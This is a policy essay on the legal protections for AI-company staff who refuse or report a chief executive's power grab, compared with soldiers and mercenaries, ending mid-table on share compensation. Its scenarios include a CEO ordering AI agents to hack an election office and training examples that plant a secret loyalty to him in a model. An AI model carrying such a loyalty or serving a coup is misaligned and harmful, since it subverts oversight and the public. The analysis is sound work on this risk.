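An AI employee in the United States commits no crime by disobeying her boss, though her employer can fire her and might sue her. Soldiers can be imprisoned for disobeying orders, but they have a single written code on when to refuse and what to report. An AI employee has to work out her position from employment law, trade-secret law and a few new statutes on AI. California's law matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

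### Refusing an instruction

Nearly all American employees work at will, which means either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. If an engineer refuses a lawful instruction because she thinks it is dangerous, the company can usually fire her for it.

Courts in most states make an exception to at-will employment for firings that violate public policy. California's exception dates from 1959, when a Teamsters official named Petermann sued his union. It had told him to lie to a committee of the state legislature, and it fired him the day after he told the truth. The appeal court let him sue because employers could otherwise use the threat of dismissal to obtain perjury. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the state's Supreme Court also let a man sue who said his oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must have a basis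 in a constitution, statute or regulation, so the employee's own opinion of the public good isn't enough.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code similarly bars employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that "would result" in a violation of a statute or regulation. In 2019 an appeal court held that the employee has to show that the activity really would have broken the law, so someone who refuses in good faith but is wrong about the law loses this protection. A soldier who refuses a doubtful order takes the same risk of being wrong, but can go to prison for it. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act is more generous and protects a refusal based on a good-faith belief that the activity would break the law.

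### Reporting what she knows

California law gives stronger protection to employees who report than to those who refuse. Under section 1102.5, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of the law. She can report it to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If the company then punishes her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

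The section doesn't stop employers from enforcing the confidentiality of trade secrets, though, and much of what an insider knows is a trade secret. Stealing one is a federal crime with a maximum of ten years in prison. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover unlawful access. An engineer can tell an official in confidence about the training data she works with, but she isn't protected if she breaks into the chief executive's files to find out who ordered it.

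Most AI staff have also signed confidentiality agreements, but these cannot lawfully block every report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, forbids companies to impede anyone from telling it about a possible securities violation. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected its employees if they report a fraud on shareholders. A chief executive who secretly made the company's main product loyal to himself would probably be misleading its shareholders. An employee trying to report a coup might find securities law easier to invoke than any law about AI.

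Another federal law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, bars defence contractors from punishing an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of "an abuse of authority" relating to a Defense Department contract. She can go to a member of Congress, an inspector general or the Justice Department, among others. The phrase "abuse of authority" comes closer to describing an executive coup than anything in the AI statutes, and the law would cover staff who work on a company's military contracts. But it exempts the intelligence agencies, and the President can dismiss some of the officials who receive disclosures. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

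### The Right to Warn letter

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they did little for AI employees worried about risks that were not yet illegal. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with such worries published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, even though OpenAI had already backed down over exit agreements that threatened departing employees' shares.

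The letter asked companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. No company seems to have adopted all four commitments as written. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, and no penalty seems to have followed.

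Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the first California bill with protections for AI whistleblowers, in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents SB 53's whistleblower protections as a response to the concerns of staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, limits its employee protections to those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That probably includes a tester who looks for dangerous behaviour but not an engineer who prepares training data, although the engineer is more likely to see someone plant a secret loyalty in a model.

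A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The act defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as Illinois does, so a bloodless power grab doesn't count. The second ground is more useful, because a large company violates the transparency rules if it breaks its own published safety framework. As in Illinois, that framework has to cover the protection of unreleased model weights. A covered employee who saw a colleague bypass those protections could report the breach without showing that anyone was plotting anything. An employee the act doesn't cover could do the same under section 1102.5.

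SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are not on the list. Whatever the reason for OpenAI's firings in October, the law does not protect an employee merely for confiding in an evaluator, even one who works inside the building with the company's permission. Adding independent evaluators to the list would be a small amendment, and it would make schemes that embed them in companies considerably more useful.

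Within those limits the protection is strong. The company can't use a contract to prevent a covered report. A fired employee can ask a judge for an early order against the company, and the judge must consider whether the firing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during any appeal. Large companies must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The board should therefore still hear of a report that accuses the chief executive.

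SB 53 protects only disclosures, so an employee who refuses to do something has to rely on the general law. Two other clauses would matter in an executive coup. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. Officials may also pass employees' reports to the federal government, so an administration might receive a report about itself.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes SB 53's secure channel and its duty to inform staff of their rights, but thinks the act falls short. A dispute at OpenAI shows one difficulty. Sayidali et al. report that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague,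 which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. California's burden of proof would help an employee in her position only after she had shown that she made a protected report. Concerns about child safety fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably need to point to some other law that she reasonably believed the launch would break.

An employee can also report a problem successfully without changing anything. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. SB 53 would entitle a covered employee to monthly updates about such a warning, but it doesn't oblige the executives to agree with her.

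### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower terms. Earlier drafts had them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York employees still have section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which since 2022 has protected people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

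Illinois's act takes effect on the same day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its anonymous reporting channel as an advance on California's law, but SB 53 already requires the same channel in nearly the same words. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed does differ in amending the state's Whistleblower Act so that any employee, covered or not, can report a violation in good faith. The Whistleblower Act also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even where nobody has broken a law, which California's section 1102.5 does not. But the AI act itself gives employees no right to sue. Few of the people who build frontier models work in Illinois, so these differences matter mostly as a pattern for other states.

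The European Union offers more protection through its 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers employees, contractors, former staff and even job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Unlike the American laws on AI, the directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, where a secret loyalty could do the most damage. European courts may also be unable to stop a company from firing an engineer in San Francisco who reports to Brussels. Google DeepMind's staff in London come under a separate British law of 1998, which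 protects reports of crimes and dangers to health or safety.

A broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is before the US Congress but has not passed. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would cover current staff, former employees and contractors. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would need to act in good faith but not to prove that anyone had broken a law. According to the press release from Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill would also protect disclosures of a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. A secret loyalty in a model that the armed forces use looks like a danger to national security even if nobody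 dies, so this bill would suit reports of a power grab better than any of the state AI laws.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending in November. If this Congress ends in January without passing it, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44. That is short of the 60 votes that most bills need, but a bill with Republican authors has a fair chance of getting the other four.

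State protections could also change under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety that would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its authors is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Neither account of the bill covers what would happen to the whistleblower terms.

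Two and a half years after the Right to Warn letter, its four requests have fared unequally:

| What the signatories asked for | What the law provides now |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | California bars contracts that block covered reports to officials or superiors. Public criticism is a matter for each company. |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | California requires an internal channel that reaches the directors, and protects reports to regulators. No independent body is involved. |
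| A culture of open criticism | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who go public as a last resort | Protection in the EU under set conditions, but none in the American AI laws |

### Duties that bind everyone

All of these laws permit an employee to report. A few federal criminal statutes come closer to requiring it, and they apply to AI staff as they do to anyone else.

Seditious conspiracy, under 18 U.S.C. 2384, is an agreement between two or more people to overthrow the government by force, or to use force to oppose its authority or obstruct its laws. The maximum sentence is 20 years. An engineer who knowingly agreed to help an armed takeover could be guilty without touching a weapon, but the statute doesn't oblige her to report other people's conspiracies. The crime also requires force, which a gradual executive coup may never use. A president can also pardon federal crimes or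 commute the sentences. Stewart Rhodes, the leader of the Oath Keepers militia, received 18 years for seditious conspiracy over the attack on the Capitol, and Trump commuted his sentence in January 2025.

Federal law does require people to report treason. Under the misprision of treason statute, 18 U.S.C. 2382, anyone who owes allegiance to the United States and knows that someone has committed treason must disclose it as soon as possible or face up to seven years in prison. The report can go to the President, a governor, or a federal or state judge, so an employee can still report if the President is the traitor. But the duty begins late. Treason means levying war on the United States or helping its enemies, and in 1807 the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy to levy war is not treason until people assemble to carry it out. An engineer who discovered such a conspiracy a month before anyone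 assembled could lawfully keep quiet.

A third statute makes it a crime to conceal a felony, but courts generally require an active step to hide it, such as deleting logs, so an employee who only stays silent generally does not violate it. Article 94 requires soldiers to report a mutiny or sedition as soon as they know or have reason to believe one is taking place.

### Three cases

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in California faces one of three situations. In the first, the chief executive tells her to have the company's AI agents break into a state election office's computers. In the second, he tells her to change the approval system so that his signature alone is enough to alter the weights of an unreleased model. In the third, she has received no order, but she finds several thousand training examples of unknown origin that teach the model to put the chief executive's wishes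 first.

| Case | Refusing | Reporting | A soldier in a similar position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the election office | A duty, in effect, because doing it is a crime | A protected permission | Must refuse |
| Give one man control of the weights | No protection | Protected only if the change breaks a law or the company's framework | Must obey a lawful order |
| Unexplained training examples | Nothing to refuse yet | Protected if she reasonably suspects a violation of law | Must report if he has reason to believe that a mutiny or sedition is under way |

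The law protects her best in the first case. Breaking into the computers is a federal crime, so she can refuse under both *Tameny* and section 1102.5 with little risk of being wrong, and she can report the instruction to the FBI. The company could still fire her, and she might wait years for compensation.

In the second case, the employee's legal protection depends on the company's own safety framework. If the company promised in it that two people must approve any change to the weights, the new system is a violation and she can report it. Without that promise, she can complain to a director, but the company can fire her for it. The chief executive could also amend the framework first, but California would then require the company to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, which gives outsiders a chance to notice. A company that specified in its framework who may change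 a model would give its staff legal protection.

The third case is the closest to what Davidson fears, and the law is vaguest here. No statute mentions secret loyalties. Selling such a model to customers under a false description could be fraud, so she might reasonably suspect a crime, and the trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations. But she would have to work out that argument herself, probably with a lawyer, and her only evidence is a strange set of examples that a colleague may be able to explain. She would be wise to use the anonymous channel and not to copy the data onto her own laptop. She would break no law by deciding that it is none of her business.

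### No crime in disobeying

The employee is better placed than the soldier in one important respect. Military law gives a soldier a reason to obey even an order he thinks is probably unlawful. Criminal law gives an employee a reason to refuse a criminal instruction, because refusing is never a crime and her boss's order is no defence if she complies. (She may have another defence if she didn't know what the work was for.) The penalty for refusing is losing her job rather than her liberty, so under the inequality drawn from Feaver's work, she needs a weaker sense of duty to refuse than a soldier does.

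This is a serious objection to copying soldiers' norms. Much of soldiers' training aims to make them obey lawful orders even when they would rather not, and AI companies don't need to instill that habit in employees who can already refuse.

The law gives an AI engineer an advantage over a soldier only when she refuses. Once the company has fired her, she loses access to its systems and can't see whether someone else did the work, and her confidentiality agreement still applies. Unlike a soldier, she can lawfully say nothing about what she was asked to do, unless the plot has already become treason. A plotter who approaches her knows this.

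## What happened when soldiers depended on a paymaster?

American soldiers get their pay and pensions from the government, whoever commands them. AI staff depend on their company for their salaries, and often for shares and promotion, and its chief executive might be the person they have to resist. Soldiers in the late Roman Republic, in Renaissance Italy and in Russia's Wagner Group similarly depended on a general or a contractor for their rewards, and in each case some followed him against the government he was meant to serve. Many other armies of this kind stayed loyal, so the cases of rebellion need to be compared with them.

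### Sulla's march on Rome

In 88 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla was one of Rome's two consuls, the chief magistrates whom the citizens elected each year. He had received command of a war in the east against Mithridates, the king of Pontus. His six legions were besieging Nola, near Naples, when the tribune Sulpicius forced through a law that gave the eastern command to Gaius Marius, a famous general who held no office. Sulpicius's armed gangs dominated the streets of Rome at the time.

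Appian, in *Civil Wars*, a Greek history from the second century AD, reports that Sulla's soldiers wanted the eastern war because it promised plunder, and feared that Marius would replace them with other men. Sulla called them together, complained of how his enemies had treated him and asked them to be ready to obey his orders, without saying what the orders would be. They understood what he meant and told him to lead them to Rome. All his senior officers except one, a financial official, then left him because they would not lead an army against their own country.

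According to Plutarch's *Life of Sulla*, the soldiers were eager to march on Rome while Sulla still hesitated. They stoned to death the officers who came to take over the army. When the Senate sent two senior magistrates to forbid the advance, the soldiers broke the magistrates' rods of office and stripped off their togas. In Rome, residents threw stones and tiles from the rooftops until Sulla threatened to burn their houses. His legions then beat a force that Marius had hastily armed, and Marius fled. Sulla passed laws against the tribunes, sent the army to Capua and carried on as consul.

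The officers' refusal is the closest thing in this story to a professional ethos at work. Pollock (2014), in *The Emergence of the Roman Politically Interventionist Legion in 88 BC*, recalls an earlier case from the same war, when Italian rebels captured Nola and made their Roman prisoners choose between changing sides and dying. All 2,000 soldiers changed sides, while their officers refused and starved to death. Pollock thinks that social pressure against betraying the state may have been stronger among officers. Sulla's officers also had careers to protect, because most came from families that competed for office in Rome, and the Republic could offer them a future that it did not offer ordinary legionaries. Whatever their reasons, their departure did not stop the march. A professional ethos among the officers alone was not enough, because the centurions, who ran the legions from day to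 day, presumably stayed.

### Were the legions clients of their generals?

The best-known explanation of why the soldiers followed Sulla comes from the Italian historian Emilio Gabba, in articles from 1949 and 1951. In 107 BC Marius had enrolled volunteers who owned no property. Gabba argued that such men had no farm to go home to, so they treated the army as a living and needed land when they left it. The state had no regular pension scheme, and only a powerful general could get them land. They therefore became his clients, which in Rome meant dependants who supported a patron in return for protection. On this view, the army came to belong to the general instead of the state.

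Historians have since disputed most of the steps. In *The Roman Army as a Political and Social Agent*, Cadiou (2025) traces the thesis to Gabba's degree dissertation and shows that Gabba restated it for decades without answering his critics. Peter Brunt thought it misleading to call the armies professional and gave clientship much less weight. Erich Gruen found no evidence of a separate "military mentality". John Rich saw no clear evidence that propertyless men made up most of the legions even at the beginning of the first century BC.

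Faszcza (2021), in *Marian Reforms, or the Long Duration of Historiographic Myth*, points out that no ancient author mentions the supposed reforms of Marius. The historian Bret Devereaux reviews the evidence in ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) and concludes that Marius took volunteers as a one-off, much as Scipio Africanus had in 205 BC and Scipio Aemilianus in 134 BC, when the Senate would not let them levy troops. Marius took over a conscript army for his next war, and conscription continued for decades after him. A conference paper that Devereaux describes in ACOUP's *Gap Week March 27 2026 Society for Military History Annual Meeting* (2026) concludes that historians must now discard nearly all of the traditional story.

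Pollock makes a different objection, that a desire for profit cannot explain why the army marched in 88 BC and not earlier. Roman soldiers had always expected plunder and looked to their commanders for it. In 107 BC a popular vote transferred the command in Africa from Quintus Metellus to Marius, much as in Sulla's case, and nobody marched on Rome. Pollock argues that other things had changed by 88 BC. Rome had just fought a war against its Italian allies, which accustomed soldiers to killing people much like themselves. Politicians had been using violence in the city for decades. The soldiers were also unsure who represented the state, since Sulla was a lawfully elected consul and the law against him had passed by force.

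This is a good argument that money was not sufficient, but it doesn't show that money was unnecessary. Pollock adds that Marius would probably have kept the army, because Rome needed experienced troops in the east and he had sent officers to take it over, not to disband it. That seems right, but soldiers act on what they fear, and Appian says Sulla's men feared being replaced. Most likely, profit gave them a reason to want Sulla in command, and the disputed law let them think they were defending the consul against usurpers.

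Appian does not mention land among their motives. It became important later, when Sulla settled his veterans after winning a second civil war, and when the Senate held up land for Pompey's men. But Pompey disbanded his army when he landed in Italy in 62 BC, and his men went home, although they did not get their land until 59 BC. Soldiers who depended on a general for their future were dangerous mainly when the general chose to use them.

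Soldiers could also abandon their paymaster. *Civil Wars* records that about 6,000 men on the losing side deserted during a battle in Sulla's second civil war, and that a legion went over to the enemy when it heard of the defeat. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's notice of Arthur Keaveney's book *The Army in the Roman Revolution* (2007) says that the general Lepidus twice lost his entire army to a rival. Soldiers swore their oath to the commander in person, but he could hardly punish disloyalty when they could defect to someone else. Keaveney confines true patronage to the privately raised armies of the civil wars, and thinks regular armies saw their general as a magistrate of the state. The reviewer broadly accepts this but still sees something of the patron in the regular generals.

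In AD 6 the emperor Augustus set up a military treasury, funded by its own taxes, that paid soldiers a fixed bonus on discharge, so they no longer needed a victorious general to provide for their old age. The reform made it harder for a general to buy an army, but Augustus had already taken over the state himself. A public paymaster protects a government from its generals but does much less to protect the public from the head of government. For AI, a public paymaster would therefore be a better defence against a company's chief executive than against a coup by the head of government.

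### Captains under contract

Italian cities in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries hired many of their soldiers through a contract called a *condotta*, and the captain who signed it was a *condottiere*. The contract fixed how many men he would bring, how long they would serve and what the city would pay. It usually gave him an advance to recruit and equip them, allowed the city's officials to count his men and horses, and let the city extend his service at the end of the term. Some contracts barred him from fighting the city for a time after he left. The city paid the captain, who paid the soldiers, so most of them had no direct tie to the city.

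Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine official, attacked the use of mercenaries in *The Prince*, written in 1513. He argued that a wage is enough to make a man enlist but not enough to make him die for his employer. He also argued that an incompetent captain will ruin the city by losing, and that a capable one, such as Francesco Sforza, will want power for himself.

When the duke of Milan died in August 1447 without a legitimate son, the citizens declared a republic and hired Sforza to fight Venice. Sforza had married the duke's daughter and hoped to inherit the duchy. In September 1448 he beat the Venetians at Caravaggio. Some of Milan's leaders wanted peace with Venice, after which they would no longer have needed him. In October he made his own agreement with the Venetians and turned his army on Milan. Venice later changed sides again, but by then his blockade was starving the city.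 In February 1450 a crowd overthrew the republic's leaders, and the city let in Sforza and his soldiers, who brought bread. He became duke the following month, and his family held Milan for most of the next half-century.

Sforza's men had strong reasons to follow him. He had inherited the core of the company from his father in 1424, so some of them had served the family for more than 25 years. The republic that hired them was short of money and only a year old when he turned on it. If he became duke, he could also give them permanent employment with the state, which no contract could.

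The historian Michael Mallett argued in *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974) that Machiavelli had judged mercenaries much too harshly. In the fifteenth century Venice and Milan in particular offered longer contracts, kept troops in peacetime and rewarded reliable captains with estates, pensions and honours. Venice also sent civilian commissioners to accompany its armies. Bartolomeo Colleoni had switched between Venice and Milan several times before he became Venice's captain-general in 1455, but he held the post until he died 20 years later. Venice paid him well for life, which gave him less reason to leave. Captains also knew that Venice had executed one of his predecessors, Carmagnola, in 1432 on suspicion of treachery.

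Mallett's account of how captains usually behaved is more persuasive than Machiavelli's. Machiavelli was making a case for citizen soldiers, and the militia he had organised for Florence broke and ran at Prato in 1512. But a system in which captains are nearly always reliable can still fail badly if one of them has an army and a claim to the throne. Machiavelli was right about how much harm an unreliable captain could do, even if he exaggerated how common such captains were.

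### Wagner and the firms that went home

The Wagner Group was a Russian private military company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had grown rich on state catering contracts, controlled it. Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid for all of it, including more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023. But the men dealt with Prigozhin's organisation. He had recruited tens of thousands of them from prisons by promising a pardon after six months at the front.

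By spring 2023 Prigozhin was publicly accusing the defence ministry of withholding ammunition from his men. On 10 June the ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Signing would have left Prigozhin without an army, and he refused. On 23 June he accused the ministry of shelling his camps, and the next morning his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight. A column drove towards Moscow and shot down several Russian aircraft, killing about a dozen airmen, and Putin called the mutiny treason.

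The column turned back that evening, roughly 200 kilometres from Moscow, after Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, brokered a deal. The authorities dropped the charges, Prigozhin agreed to go to Belarus, and men who had not taken part could sign contracts with the ministry. Hardly any regular units had joined him, though few had tried to stop him. In Singh's terms, he never persuaded the rest of the army that his victory was inevitable.

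Putin told the newspaper Kommersant that he had met Wagner's commanders on 29 June and offered to let them keep serving together under the man who had actually led them in the field. By his account, many of them nodded, until Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and could not see them, said that the men did not agree. Putin had an interest in telling it this way. Still, the offer was shrewd, because it would have let the men keep their wages and comrades without Prigozhin. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August, and many of his men moved into units under state control.

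Other firms had grievances over pay and did not rebel. Executive Outcomes, a South African company made up largely of former soldiers, began fighting Revolutionary United Front rebels for the government of Sierra Leone in 1995. The government fell badly behind on its payments and still owed the company millions of dollars when it withdrew in early 1997, after a peace agreement required foreign troops to leave. That May, the country's own soldiers overthrew the president. Paying soldiers directly gives a state little protection if it pays them badly and they think they could do better by taking over.

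Blackwater, an American company that guarded diplomats in Iraq, stayed loyal to its client because it depended on American contracts and its American staff had homes, families and bank accounts within reach of American courts. That loyalty did not stop its guards from killing 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in September 2007. When the company lost its work in Iraq, it changed its name and looked for other customers.

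### What the rebels had in common

| Force | Who paid the men | Who could promise them a future | Time together | What the state had done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulla's legions, 88 BC | The state paid wages; the general shared out plunder | Whoever commanded in the east | At least a year of hard fighting | Replaced their general by a disputed law | Marched on Rome |
| Sforza's company, 1448–50 | Sforza, out of his employers' fees | Sforza, if he became duke | More than 25 years for the core | Ran short of money and considered peace | Took Milan |
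| Wagner, 2023 | The state, through Prigozhin | Prigozhin, until the state made a rival offer | Years for veterans, months for convicts | Ordered them to sign with the ministry | Rebelled for a day |
| Colleoni's troops, 1455–75 | Venice, through Colleoni | Venice | Many years for the core | Kept paying | Stayed loyal |
| Executive Outcomes, 1995–97 | Sierra Leone, in arrears, through the firm | The firm, with work elsewhere | Years, for many | Defaulted, then ended the contract | Went home |

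Five cases that historians remember partly because they were dramatic cannot establish a law, but unpaid wages look less important than one might expect. Executive Outcomes faced the clearest default and left quietly, while Wagner rebelled even though the Russian state was paying it about a billion dollars a year. In all three rebellions, a government threatened to separate the soldiers from the person through whom they expected their rewards. Sulla lost his command, Prigozhin was about to lose his army, and peace would have left Sforza without a job.

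Soldiers with a grievance also needed a realistic way to act on it. Executive Outcomes could find other clients, and its few hundred men could not easily have run Sierra Leone. Sforza, by contrast, had a claim to a duchy and enough troops to enforce it.

Long service together probably helped men trust each other, but it does not distinguish the rebels from the loyal forces in the table. Doubt about who represented the state seems to have mattered more. Sulla, Sforza and Prigozhin could each tell their men that they were not traitors. Sulla was a consul, Sforza had married into the old ruling family, and Prigozhin insisted that he opposed only the defence ministry, not the president.

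### Which conditions could hold at an AI company?

Nearly all AI staff depend on one employer for pay and prospects. Their position is closest to that of Sulla's legions, because the company pays their wages and will keep paying them under a new chief executive. But much of their expected wealth may be in shares. If they believe the shares will collapse without the current chief executive, they have a reason to treat him as their paymaster, just as the legions believed their plunder depended on Sulla's command.

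The same trigger could occur at an AI company. A board that dismissed a chief executive for planning a power grab would be doing what the Romans did when they took away Sulla's command, and he could tell the staff that the new leadership would replace them, sell the company or shut it down. OpenAI's staff rallied to Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023, although nobody had accused him of anything like a coup. A board that wanted a better result would announce in the dismissal message that everyone keeps their job, pay and shares. Putin made roughly that offer to Wagner's commanders, but five days too late.

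Staff could also be unsure who was in the right. Legionaries at least knew that a march on Rome was forbidden, but an engineer whose chief executive asks her to keep his access open might think the request was part of an ordinary quarrel between managers.

The comparison with soldiers is much weaker on long service together, because the leading AI companies have grown so fast that most of their people are recent recruits. A plotter could still choose a few colleagues who have worked with him for a decade and owe him their careers.

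The state never promised AI staff anything, so it cannot default on them as it could on soldiers. For the same reason, an employee who sides with the public against her company usually has no one else to pay her. The SEC is a partial exception. It pays some whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. These awards can be large, but they take years to arrive, cover only violations of securities law, and depend on an agency whose leaders the president appoints. A fund that replaced the pay of insiders who lost their jobs for reporting a power grab would do for AI staff some of what Augustus's treasury did for soldiers. It would need to be independent of the president as well as the companies, whereas Augustus's treasury was never independent of the emperor.

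Several of the soldiers' advantages depended on having weapons. Legionaries could take their reward from the people they defeated, kill the officers who came to replace their general, and ignore the courts once they controlled the city. Engineers can do none of this. Their salaries reach them through banks, and their shares are worth something only while customers, investors and courts treat the company as legitimate. A judge who froze the company's accounts could stop its staff's pay within days, whereas Sulla's men could feed themselves from the countryside. This should make it harder for a chief executive than for a general to keep his followers' support in an open revolt, unless he already had AI systems that could fight, in which case he would need few of his staff.

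A secret plot would require much less of AI researchers than Sulla required of his soldiers. He needed thousands of men to march openly on Rome, where some would die. A chief executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would need a few people to do the work and the rest to avoid asking about it, and a comfortable salary may be enough to buy that.

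## How does pay in company shares change the cost of refusing?

Staff at frontier AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, and the price of those shares can depend on who runs the company. An employee who exposes her chief executive's power grab therefore risks both her job and the value of shares she has already earned. An officer's largest deferred reward is a pension, which follows a formula set by Congress and doesn't depend on who commands him.

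### Salary, shares and ways to sell

When a company grants an employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, she earns them by staying, which is called vesting. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes the usual schedule at technology companies. Nothing vests until the end of her first year, when she earns a quarter of the award, and the rest vests gradually over the next three years. If she leaves, she generally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

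OpenAI's share pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, puts this at around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they listed. The total has kept growing, and reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found a similar pattern in the British subsidiary's accounts, where most of the cost was salaries and share awards. A few very large awards can pull these averages well above what a typical engineer gets.

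Salaries are high but much smaller. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior job dealing with AI risk, at $555,000 plus shares. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* describes a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative assistant that offered $140,000 to $190,000 and promised that shares would be a major part of the package.

Companies also use shares and bonuses to stop people leaving. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, reports that OpenAI paid one-off retention bonuses in August 2025, a few worth millions, after Meta hired away more than 20 of its staff, some with very large offers. OpenAI then dropped its rule that new staff must work six months before any shares vest.

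Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so OpenAI has arranged tender offers, in which investors buy employees' shares. Insider.gr's *Η OpenAI ολοκλήρωσε την πώληση μετοχών ύψους 7 δισ. ενόψει ενδεχόμενης IPO* lists offers of $1.5 billion in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, and one of about $7 billion that finished this August. OpenAI can decide who takes part and on what terms. In the 2024 sale, each person could sell at most $10 million, and Fortune (2024) reported that current employees would take priority over former ones if too many people wanted to sell. Quitting could therefore make even vested shares harder to sell.

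A public listing weakens that hold. Anthropic (2026) filed for one on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes results early next year. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* notes that the early selling windows also cover former employees, so people who leave don't have to wait longer to sell in those windows.

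OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June (Eadicicco and Duffy 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*), but Sam Altman has since ruled out 2026, citing timing and AI safety. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson 2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, on the new date. Until the company lists, its staff still depend mainly on arranged sales to turn their shares into cash.

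### A researcher and an officer

Suppose an AI researcher with $4 million in shares, half of them unvested, and an Army lieutenant colonel with 17 years of service each receive an instruction that looks like preparation for a power grab. Each can quit, refuse, or comply and say nothing.

Under the formula that covers most officers who joined before 2018, an officer with 20 years of service can retire on half the average basic pay of his three best-paid years, paid for life and adjusted for inflation. If that average is $11,000 a month, his pension will be $66,000 a year. He would be in his early forties, so he might draw it for 40 years. Discounted at 2% a year above inflation, the pension is worth about $1.7 million today, and if he resigns now he gets none of it.

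| Choice | Researcher | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Keeps $2 million, loses $2 million | Loses a pension worth about $1.7 million |
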